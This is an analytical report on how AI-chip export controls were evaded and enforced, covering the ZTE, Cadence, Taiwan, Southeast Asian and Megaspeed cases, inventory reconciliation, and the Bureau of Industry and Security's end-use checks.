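Stanton, the monitor, was already in place when ZTE sent the false letter of July 2017. BIS attributes ZTE's admission to a request BIS made seven months later. This is only weak evidence against Stanton, whose job was to review the export compliance programme, not to check bonuses.

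The US government lifted the ban under a new settlement in June 2018. ZTE had to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, and BIS chose a "special compliance coordinator" for ten years, according to JD Supra. The coordinator reported to both ZTE's leadership and BIS, as Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement* explains, and had a staff of at least six at ZTE's expense. ZTE also agreed to give the US government easier access to verify its shipments (The Express Tribune), which was probably the most useful change because goods are harder to alter than files.

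In October 2018 Kinkeade extended Stanton's term to 2022 and widened his powers to match the coordinator's (Strumpf, 2018, *U.S. Judge Orders China's ZTE to Two More Years of Monitoring*). So for his first year and a half, the court's monitor had less authority than the government later thought necessary.

### Cadence: a customer with two names

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and specialised hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls. In the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence admits supplying a Chinese military university under another name for about five years. Some staff at its Shanghai subsidiary hid this from colleagues.

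In February 2015, BIS added the National University of Defense Technology to its Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive US goods. The university had used American components in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff that sales to the university would need a licence.

The Shanghai office already had a customer called Central South CAD Center, at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, that address does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. In May 2015, Cadence's head of sales in China warned colleagues to call the customer "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. In 2019, a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly report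 that linked the customer to the Chinese army and resend it without the reference.

These staff hid the customer's name but little else. Technicians installed Cadence's hardware on the campus, and the support database listed professors at university email addresses. Cadence had the evidence in its own files while it made 56 illegal exports, worth about $45.3 million.

Cadence's US compliance staff discovered this in mid-2020, when they reviewed their Chinese accounts after BIS changed its rules on military customers. They found no public record that the customer existed, then noticed the email addresses and the equipment on the campus. Cadence cut the customer off that September. The company had only one export control officer until 2019, which may be why nobody had looked earlier.

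ZTE's leaders could order staff to clean the databases, but a salesperson usually can't stop the repair desk from recording where a machine is. Service records are therefore worth checking when the suspected insider works in sales.

Cadence then agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer, and it is harder to blame Shanghai alone for that decision. Cadence had checked that Phytium was a separate legal entity and obtained a signed assurance that no one on the Entity List would use the products. But in October 2020 the customer's head had complained to a senior Cadence executive that the centre "is effectively" Phytium, and other executives saw the message.

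That December, an employee preparing the annual inventory audit wrote that the two "are the same customer". The employee still planned to send a separate form for each, because they had different names in Cadence's system. Both forms were to go to one professor at the military university, so two reassuring replies would have relied on the word of one person.

BIS sent Cadence a subpoena in February 2021, and the company stopped dealing with Phytium at the end of March. The salesperson responsible for both accounts remained employed there until September 2024. Commissions that may have come from the university made up almost half of that person's pay in 2020. They made up less than 1.5% of the pay of each of three more senior colleagues, so commissions do little to explain why those colleagues took part.

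The plea agreement, which needed a judge's approval, set criminal penalties of about $117.8 million and three years of probation. Prosecutors withheld full credit for cooperation, partly because Cadence had not done enough to arrange interviews with certain employees in China. They still decided Cadence didn't need a monitor, because it had improved its compliance programme and would report on its own progress. The company is therefore the main source of evidence about whether its reforms work.

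### Taiwan: accomplices along the supply chain

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), they include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, the chief executive of the distributor Albatron, a project manager at a data-centre company, and the head of a customs clearance firm. Prosecutors charged eight with breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth in a related case about money allegedly taken from Albatron.

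The buyer, a server trader called Flying Tiger Technology, was on Nvidia's list of approved customers. It allegedly ordered 130 servers for a rented site in Taiwan. Staff from Nvidia and Super Micro had to inspect the site for any order of more than eight servers. Prosecutors allege the defendants knew the site lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers and hid this. The Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang (not the Super Micro manager in the New York case), allegedly told Nvidia the required checks had been done.

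If this is true, Nvidia and Super Micro could not have relied on each other's checks, because both had an insider in the scheme. Asking the data centre might not have helped either, since one of its managers is a defendant. As in the Super Micro case, the electricity supplier was still an outsider they could have asked.

AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers allegedly reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the other 56 on their way to a company in Japan, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Super Micro told AP that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. It is unclear whether the company's information or the customs stop came first.

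Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants, including Chang. Flying Tiger's owner or manager, whom they accuse of making more than $21.2 million, was still at large when they announced the charges. The allegations have not been proved in court.

### Houston, Tampa, Thailand and Singapore

**Houston.** According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings from the goods and relabelled them as SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. An official who relied on the label would not have known that the box held controlled chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texan, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in the wider investigation. Those pleas do not prove the relabelling charges against other people.

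Prosecutors in Tampa allege that a company called Janford Realtor acted as the buyer for Nvidia processors bound for China. They say it had never completed a property deal, so a seller who asked about its business might have become suspicious. A grand jury indicted four people in November 2025. EconoTimes covers this and four other US cases, and reports guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't specify which defendants these involved. The allegations about Janford are therefore best treated as unproven.

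**Thailand.** In October 2023 an American, Tommy Shad English, allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company and signed a certificate that they were not going to China. The seller became suspicious when he asked it to copy in two associates, one with a company in China, but nobody from the Thai company. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user, and the sale collapsed. An order for 500 more servers in the name of another Thai company also collapsed. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* announced charges, which remain accusations, against all three men.

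In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. Singapore doesn't generally enforce other countries' export controls, so the alleged crime was deceiving the suppliers. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said an anonymous tip had started the investigation. Tips like this are a reason governments might offer rewards to informants. The court adjourned the case repeatedly in 2025, and no trial had begun by that summer.

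### Who was complicit, and what exposed them

| Case and standing | Complicit party | Control defeated | False evidence | Source of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, Iranian sales (admitted) | Senior leadership | Customs declarations; review by outside lawyers and accountants | Declarations without the US items; purged databases; false statements to counsel | Reuters for the early sales; not stated for the renewed ones |
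| ZTE, discipline (admitted) | The company, which sent the false letters | Terms of the settlement with BIS | Letters about reprimands and reduced bonuses | BIS's request for pay records |
| Cadence (admitted) | Sales staff in Shanghai; later, executives approved the transfer to Phytium | Customer screening | An alias and a non-existent address | US compliance staff, using Cadence's own records |
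| Taiwan (alleged) | Buyer, distributor, data-centre manager, and insiders at Nvidia and Super Micro | Approved-customer list; site inspection | End-user papers; a claim that checks were complete | Customs officers; Super Micro says it also cooperated |
| Houston (relabelling alleged) | Intermediaries | Identification of goods by label | SANDKYAN labels | Not stated |
| Tampa (alleged) | Front company | Customer screening | A property firm posing as the buyer | Not stated |
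| Thailand (alleged) | Buyers only | None; both sales failed | End-user certificates | Questions from the seller and the chip maker |
| Singapore (alleged) | Buyers | Suppliers' end-user checks | Statements about the end user | Anonymous tip |

Where the source of discovery is known, the evidence was usually something the complicit people had not prepared for the checker. ZTE had not drawn up its pay records to persuade BIS, and Cadence's technicians were not trying to reassure the compliance team when they recorded where they had installed a machine. The Thai orders are a partial exception, because English himself allegedly supplied the email addresses that exposed the deception. The important difference in that case is that nobody at the seller or the chip maker appears to have been helping him.

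### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

These cases include only schemes that were caught and that the authorities chose to charge, so the number of failed checks among them doesn't show that most checks fail. Measuring how often audits miss diversion would require knowing about all the schemes that faced an audit, including those that nobody has discovered.

Suppose 20 complicit buyers face audits. The audits expose ten, and the sellers quietly cancel those orders. The other ten pass, and eight of them are later prosecuted. The audits missed half of the schemes, but the court records show eight audit failures and no successes.

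Now suppose there are 200 complicit buyers. Audits again expose ten, investigators again prosecute eight of those that passed, and 182 are never caught. The audits have missed 95% of the schemes, but the court records are the same.

The records can therefore make audits look too weak, because they leave out suspicious orders that a seller stopped without anyone being charged. The Thai case is a partial exception, because prosecutors brought charges even though both sales had failed. The records can also make audits look too strong if the most successful schemes are never discovered.

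Careful smugglers are also likely to be under-represented. In the Thai case, one defendant allegedly texted another a warning not to mention China in writing, and investigators later obtained the message. A group that discussed its plans only in person would be harder to catch and prosecute. For the same reason, readers can't use the last column of the table to rank methods of discovery. A method could appear there often because it works well, because governments use it often, or because it produces evidence suited to a courtroom.

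The cases are still good evidence of how checks can fail. ZTE's plea alone proves that a company can deceive outside accountants by editing the databases they rely on. Estimating how often checks fail would take a different kind of study. A government could, for example, pick 50 buyers at random from those that had passed an audit, visit them with little notice, and check every server against the chip maker's records.

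## Stock counts and trade records: the Megaspeed case

Auditors use reconciliation, the comparison of independent records, to find goods that are missing from a company's stock. Its most prominent use with AI chips involved Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, most of them in Malaysia. Bloomberg's reporters found that the company had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia's staff had seen in Megaspeed's data centres.

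Nobody has published a full count, so the real gap may be smaller. In December 2026, US prosecutors alleged that servers went to China on Megaspeed's behalf. The allegation makes an innocent explanation less likely, but it doesn't establish how many chips are missing.

### How reconciliation works

The calculation is simple:

opening stock + receipts − recorded departures = expected stock

The auditor then counts what is there. If the count is lower than the expected stock, either chips are missing or one of the records is wrong.

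Suppose a company has 1,000 chips in January. Customs records show that it imported 5,000 more during the year, and it has papers for 700 that it sold or returned. It should have 5,300 in December, but the auditors find 4,800, so 500 are missing. The table compares this case with two in which the company supplies a false figure.

| | True records | Company leaves out a delivery | Company invents a sale |
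|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Receipts | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Recorded departures | 700 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Expected stock | 5,300 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Stock found | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Gap | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The same 500 chips are missing from all three columns. Auditors therefore have to get records of receipts from someone other than the audited company, such as customs, a freight company or the server maker. They also need outside confirmation of departures, ideally from the buyer and from inspecting the buyer's stock. During the count, they need to check that each server is real and hasn't already been counted, since dummy servers or machines counted twice would make up for the missing chips in the total.

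A gap between the trade records and the stock count doesn't show where the missing chips went. Even if the two match exactly, the company may still be breaking the law, because a match doesn't show who owns the company or who uses the chips.

### The two sides of the Megaspeed sum

Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of December 2025 into Megaspeed's imports. Between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells), worth at least $4.6 billion. More than half were Blackwells, the generation after the H100 and H200. The firm Big Trade Data compiled the import figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records.

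Customs records are much better evidence of what chips Megaspeed received than the company's own stock list. They are not completely independent of Megaspeed, because importers or their agents normally fill in the declarations. But the company could not easily have changed them afterwards, and it's hard to see why it would have declared chips it never received.

The evidence of how much stock was found is weaker. According to Cryptopolitan, inventory details shared with US officials showed only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres that Nvidia's teams visited. An Nvidia official said that staff had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official declined to say whether the number of stored chips matched the number still unaccounted for.

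*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell product, in November 2025. It would be unfair to expect these to be in a data centre by December. But half of 136,000 is 68,000, so about 50,000 Blackwells or more had probably arrived earlier, most of them over six months before Bloomberg's article. If the data centres held a few thousand, the warehouses would have had to hold nearly all the rest.

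### What Nvidia said its visits confirmed

In October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times, for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, that staff had visited Megaspeed several times, most recently that week, and "found no evidence of diversion". He said the company was "running a small commercial cloud". That is an odd way to describe Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, but it may accurately describe the few thousand chips that Nvidia's staff saw running.

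In mid-November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its visits had confirmed that the GPUs its partners shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". To know that, its staff would have needed a complete list of the chips and a way to account for all of them. By mid-December, Nvidia had checked more warehouses but claimed only to have identified "substantially" all the products. It did not say how many chips it found in those warehouses, and said it would visit again.

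Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg later found two problems with what Nvidia had told US officials. Nvidia's count of the chips that Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Nvidia had also said that its staff visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them denied holding any of Megaspeed's equipment. Nvidia would not discuss the denials with Bloomberg.

The low count matters because Nvidia's staff may have relied on it when they inspected the warehouses. If they did, they could have found every chip it covered and honestly reported that nothing was missing, while 50,000 others were somewhere else. Bloomberg's finding does not establish that this happened, but it makes "substantially all" weak evidence until Nvidia gives the total it started from.

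The indictment of 8 December 2026 suggests one way such a count could come out low. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. A supplier searching its sales files for Megaspeed's name would not have found these servers. At eight chips each, 1,000 servers would account for only about 8,000 of the 50,000.

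### Innocent explanations

A gap between imports and visible chips can arise without diversion. The table lists the main alternative explanations and evidence that would rule out each one.

| Explanation | What would exclude it |
|---|---|
| The chips are in storage | A count of every warehouse at the same time that fails to find them, using serial numbers from the server makers |
| Installation is running late | Landlords' records that power and space were ready long ago, or a later count that still falls short |
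| Customs data count some chips twice, for example if they moved between Malaysia and Indonesia | Import records in which no serial number or freight document appears twice |
| Customs data confuse units, such as whole boards and single chips | Server makers' invoices that give the same number of chips |
| Megaspeed imported chips for another firm, or resold them lawfully | A denial from the other firm, or a count at its site that does not find them |
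| Nvidia's staff did not visit every data centre | A complete list of sites from landlords and electricity suppliers, followed by visits |

Nvidia's explanation has been that the chips are in storage. This is possible, but a company that rents out computing power earns nothing from chips in storage, and tens of thousands of idle Blackwells would be worth well over a billion dollars. Installation delays could explain why Megaspeed had to store them, but that explanation was already weak in December 2025, when the chips had been there for six months, and it has become weaker since.

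A confusion of units seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the import figures work out at about $34,000 per chip overall and $45,000 per GB300, which are believable prices for single chips. But this check would be circular if whoever compiled the data had estimated the number of chips from the value of the shipments. Double counting is harder to rule out because the data cover two neighbouring countries where Megaspeed does business, though it would have to affect tens of thousands of chips to close the gap.

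Electricity capacity provides a rough check on the chip count that doesn't depend on Megaspeed or Nvidia. Bridge Data Centers, apparently Megaspeed's largest landlord, ended its contract at a Malaysian site and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. If each chip and its share of the server draws between 1.3 and 2 kilowatts, that capacity could run between about 34,000 and 53,000 chips. All 136,000 chips would need roughly 180 to 270 megawatts. Megaspeed had other sites, so this doesn't prove that chips were missing. A list of its power contracts would quickly show whether it ever had enough power to run all the chips it bought.

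### Evidence from inside China

Investigators can also look for restricted machines in China. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that traced a GB300 server rack back to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. The data centre had links to Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed. A traced machine is better evidence of diversion than a gap in a stock count, because the count may have missed machines stored in another warehouse. But one rack accounts for few of the missing chips, and investigators would still have to trace it from Gigabyte through Megaspeed.

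Bloomberg's earlier investigation had found more ambiguous evidence. In a 2024 Mandarin presentation to investors, Megaspeed boasted of a very large computing cluster in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding was advertising jobs working on restricted Nvidia chips near a site in Shanghai. The advertisements suggest that the Chinese company had such chips or expected to get them. The shared branding is weaker evidence that any such chips came from Megaspeed.

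### Why a full count might not clear Megaspeed

If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were in China, exports of advanced AI chips to it would have needed a licence since November 2023. In that case, the imports could have been illegal even if every chip were still in Malaysia.

Nvidia told The New York Times that a company outside China wholly owned Megaspeed and that it had "no China shareholders". But C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, examined corporate records and found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Megaspeed also began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. This doesn't prove Chinese control, because a shareholder can have ties to China without acting for a Chinese parent. To establish control, investigators would need to find out who put up the money and who could replace the directors.

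Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips at many of its Southeast Asian sites to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. This was largely lawful before the November 2026 rule, so finding Alibaba's work on a Megaspeed server would not have shown that the server had been diverted.

### The official inquiry

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published on 16 November, gives the US government's account. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials conducted an on-site end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments describe as the chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal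 investigation.

The departments don't say what the agents found or whether they counted any chips. The presence of Singaporean officials suggests that the visit was in Singapore, but most of Megaspeed's hardware was in Malaysia. If so, the agents could have questioned managers and collected papers, but they could not have accounted for Megaspeed's full stock.

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence in their own inquiries but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and that investigations continue. In December 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations so far. A large gap is still possible, because holding fewer chips than expected is not in itself an offence.

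On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule contains no finding that diversion had occurred.

The first reported criminal charges over Megaspeed came on 8 December, against Shao in the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that some of Megaspeed's customers had "ties to the Chinese military". Shao is a fugitive, and the charges have not been tested in court. Megaspeed is not a defendant and has denied wrongdoing. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang either, though Farrell reports that they are investigating her alleged involvement.

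### Did Commerce drop the case?

The New York Times reported on 9 November that Commerce investigators were months into their work when it "came to a sudden halt". Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces the opening of the article, whose headline links the halt to Nvidia. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by Stanciuc, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of chip export controls, in late summer 2025. Teter asked whether BIS had played a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang.

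The departments published their statement partly to correct what they called "inaccurate information" in the press, but they did not say which reports they meant. They say the case went to the Justice Department after the June check, as cases that might lead to prosecution normally do. They do not mention Teter's call or whether it had any effect.

Both accounts could be partly right. Commerce's investigators may have stopped because prosecutors had taken over, and Nvidia's lawyer may have called at about the same time. To show that the call caused the halt, someone would need to produce the instruction to stop and the reason for it. The December indictment is evidence that the government as a whole did not abandon the matter, but it doesn't explain why BIS took 17 months after its visit to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

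That delay caused an argument inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce, saying that other departments had pushed for the listing and "Commerce had the pen", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China. If Trump is right, the delay was diplomatic and doesn't suggest that BIS thought the evidence was weak.

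### The supplier as inspector

Nvidia has information that other inspectors would struggle to get. It designed the chips, knows which server makers bought them, and can ask those firms for serial numbers and delivery dates. Its staff can also tell whether a server is the right model and works properly.

Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that most of Nvidia's data-centre chips pass through distributors, server makers and cloud firms before they reach an end user. Nvidia therefore depends on these partners to say who bought what, and the count that was 50,000 too low concerned these sales.

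A supplier can also delegate the inspections. After an earlier request from Commerce, Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to OODAloop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*, which relays a report by The Information. Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had so far escaped detection in Super Micro's inspections. This evidence is anecdotal, and smugglers whom inspectors had caught were less likely to give interviews.

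Nvidia also had reasons not to find a gap. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of its products, and proof of diversion would have embarrassed Nvidia and strengthened the case for tighter controls. But Megaspeed's purchases were a small part of Nvidia's total sales, and Nvidia could face serious penalties for misleading officials. The conflict of interest is a reason to seek figures from outside the company, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia's staff lied.

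A chipmaker's compliance team would find it awkward to investigate a customer run by someone with close personal ties to the chipmaker's chief executive, even if the chief executive never interfered. An outside investigator would avoid this conflict because they would not work for the chief executive.

What Nvidia knew, and when, is still unclear. Teter told lawmakers that US authorities first asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). The joint statement mentions only a May 2025 request. Megaspeed completed most of its Nvidia chip purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. If Teter's date is right, Nvidia knew before the largest deliveries that the authorities were interested in this customer. A request for records does not prove guilt, but it was a good reason to check where the earlier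 chips had gone before shipping more.

Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that Commerce later allowed. But in mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. That is hard to reconcile with a ban, though Nvidia may have been describing a conversation from before June. Malaysian records also show that Megaspeed received 17,544 new GB300s that November, worth $787 million, far too much for spare parts. The ban did not stop this delivery, perhaps because a server maker was completing an old order or perhaps because somebody bought the chips under another name.

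In May 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion to China, and argued that Nvidia's systems were too large to smuggle easily and that customers monitored themselves (Fortune, 2025). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

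Nvidia plans to appoint a compliance officer. The officer will be more effective if they can stop partners' shipments, see their serial-number files and go directly to independent directors. Outsiders would still have to trust Nvidia's account of any count unless the company also published the totals.

### Megaspeed's proposed census

In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance independently, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

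A company that has 136,000 chips can prove it fairly easily by letting outsiders in to read the serial numbers. Faking that many working machines would be much harder than filling three warehouses with dummies, so a complete count that found all the chips would be strong evidence against large-scale diversion.

The law firm's review could also fail the way the review of ZTE did, when outside lawyers and accountants relied on what ZTE gave them. Megaspeed is paying the law firm, and lawyers normally owe their clients confidentiality, so the company might be able to keep a bad result to itself. The firm would need to get the import total from customs and the server makers, because a census that starts from Megaspeed's own list would miss any chip left off it. The firm would also need to visit all the sites at about the same time and confirm any sales with the buyers.

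A census in 2027 also can't prove where a chip was in 2025. Megaspeed has lost a large site in Malaysia, so some hardware may have moved for ordinary reasons. Records from inside the machines might help if they survive. BIS could make the census much more convincing by choosing the sites itself, sending its own people and receiving the results at the same time as Megaspeed.

### What trade data reveal about total diversion

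C4ADS's September 2026 study covered more than Megaspeed. It found from Chinese government records that universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips in Southeast Asian trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

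The Chinese procurement records are valuable because they come from the receiving end and don't depend on a seller's end-user certificate, though a contract doesn't quite prove delivery. The trade data can only include shipments whose papers named the chips, so they miss any that were falsely described. C4ADS acknowledges that its totals "almost certainly understate" the problem.

The two totals add up to about $15 million, or roughly 0.3% of the value of Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS also gives the $4.6 billion import figure but attributes it to Bloomberg and The New York Times. Its study therefore provides new evidence about Megaspeed's owners but does not independently confirm the company's imports.

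Estimates of the total number of chips that have reached China are much larger and much less certain. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* cites Bloomberg for an older estimate by US officials of about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips, but doesn't explain how the officials arrived at it. People familiar with the investigations also told Bloomberg that they doubted any network could smuggle more than 100,000 high-end processors.

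The research group Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July 2025. At Megaspeed's average import price of $34,000 per chip, that would be about 30,000 chips, or perhaps half as many if Chinese buyers paid double. A few months of smuggling may therefore have equalled most or all of the officials' total, but the two figures are difficult to compare because the officials' total is a number of chips, the smuggling figure is a dollar value, and they cover different periods.

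The suspected Megaspeed gap, the alleged Super Micro diversion and these estimates may include some of the same chips, so it would be wrong to add them together. Prosecutors now allege that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed, and the Financial Times figure covers the same months as the alleged rush of shipments in spring 2025. Even so, if 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips did go to China, Megaspeed alone would account for twice as many as US officials once estimated for the whole country.

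## Government end-use checks: capacity, access and results

BIS relies on end-use checks more than on any other method to find out whether exported goods are where they should be. In a check, an officer can enter a warehouse and count what is there, if the foreign company and its government agree. BIS makes fewer than 2,000 checks a year, across all kinds of goods, and usually arranges them in advance.

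### How BIS arranges and grades a check

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives the fullest public description of end-use checks. The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, examined checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The bureau has since agreed to change some of its procedures.

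A compliance specialist first searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers. Once BIS approves the selection, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, then agrees a date with the US embassy and the host government. BIS sends special agents from the United States to countries that no officer covers. The inspector general's account gives no standard notice period.

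Before the visit, the specialist asks the exporter for documents such as the licence, the export declaration, the invoice and pictures of the product, but isn't required to obtain them. The inspector general's examples of these documents leave out the manufacturer's list of serial numbers, which is the most useful one for AI servers.

At the site, the officer checks whether the goods are there and whether the company is using them as declared, then recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the end user is complying fully with the licence and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company would not cooperate or could not be found.

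A supervisor in BIS makes the final decision, often without seeing the evidence. The inspector general reviewed 157 files and found that 111 lacked shipping records or material that officers had collected on site. For seven checks, the specialists could not find any documents, not even the officer's trip report. Most of the 157 checks had unfavourable or unverified results, so the files may not be typical. Losing photographs is serious when a company is complicit, because an investigator could later use them to show that a buyer had presented the same machine twice.

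BIS also chose its targets haphazardly. Most of the eight specialists did not know or use its main guidance on selection. One searched shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. The inspector general had reported similar inconsistencies in 2020, and BIS had responded with guides that explained how to enter data but not how to pick risky shipments.

### When a company or government refuses

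Under international law, a country's officials need another country's consent to enforce their own laws there. BIS's special agents have full police powers in the United States, but an officer in Malaysia or China can't force open a warehouse, seize a server or make an employee answer questions. BIS's leverage comes from its ability to restrict the company's future purchases.

The mildest measure is an internal watch list, which flags the company if its name appears in a licence application. The next is the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through a check. Exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply a listed company, and they need a signed statement from it before shipping goods that don't require a licence. A complicit buyer will readily sign that statement. The Entity List is much harsher, because suppliers to a company on it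 need a licence that BIS may well refuse.

Host governments can also block a check. Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS starts the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if its government has prevented a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List if the government is still preventing it 60 days later.

BIS has not always acted when a check could not be completed. Officers could not complete 94 of the Russia-related checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and only eight of these led to a listing on the Unverified List. In one case, a company did not respond to BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing the company, but the specialist never put it forward. BIS left 15 parties off even its internal watch list and took nearly two years to add one of the others. It still uses the Unverified List, and in April 2025 it added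 18 parties and removed five, according to Export Compliance Daily.

A complicit company that is asked for a visit can refuse and risk being listed, or let the officer in and stage a display. If these lapses mean that refusal often has no consequences, refusing is the easier choice. Even a prompt listing applies only to the named company, and the people behind a front company can set up another one.

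An innocent company can also fail a check, for instance because it has moved or its government would not admit the officer. According to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), failed or inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put parties on watch lists by mistake. An unverified result is a good reason to stop shipping until someone resolves the doubt, but it does not prove diversion.

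### How much BIS can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That was about a quarter more than its annual average for fiscal 2022 and 2023, when it made 2,988 checks in total. Only 54 of the 2025 checks took place before BIS decided on a licence, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications.

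Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of the end-use checks. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, when it asked for money to increase that to 30. Each officer therefore handled about 135 checks a year, which leaves less than two working days per check, including travel and the report. The officers also have to deal with local governments and businesses. Two days might be enough to confirm that a laboratory has its microscope, but not to test several hundred servers.

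Congress has since paid for more officers. BIS is seeking another 40 for fiscal 2027, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Its total budget would rise from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq. Enforcement funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million, according to Torres Trade Law, which also reports that BIS's investigators have more leads than they can handle.

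The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan even though its funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024. The Commerce inspector general recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a target would push officers to rush and that the number depends on changing priorities and on where officers can get access. Rushing is a real danger, but BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks. Without an estimate of how many checks are needed, it is hard to judge whether 40 more officers would be too many or far too few.

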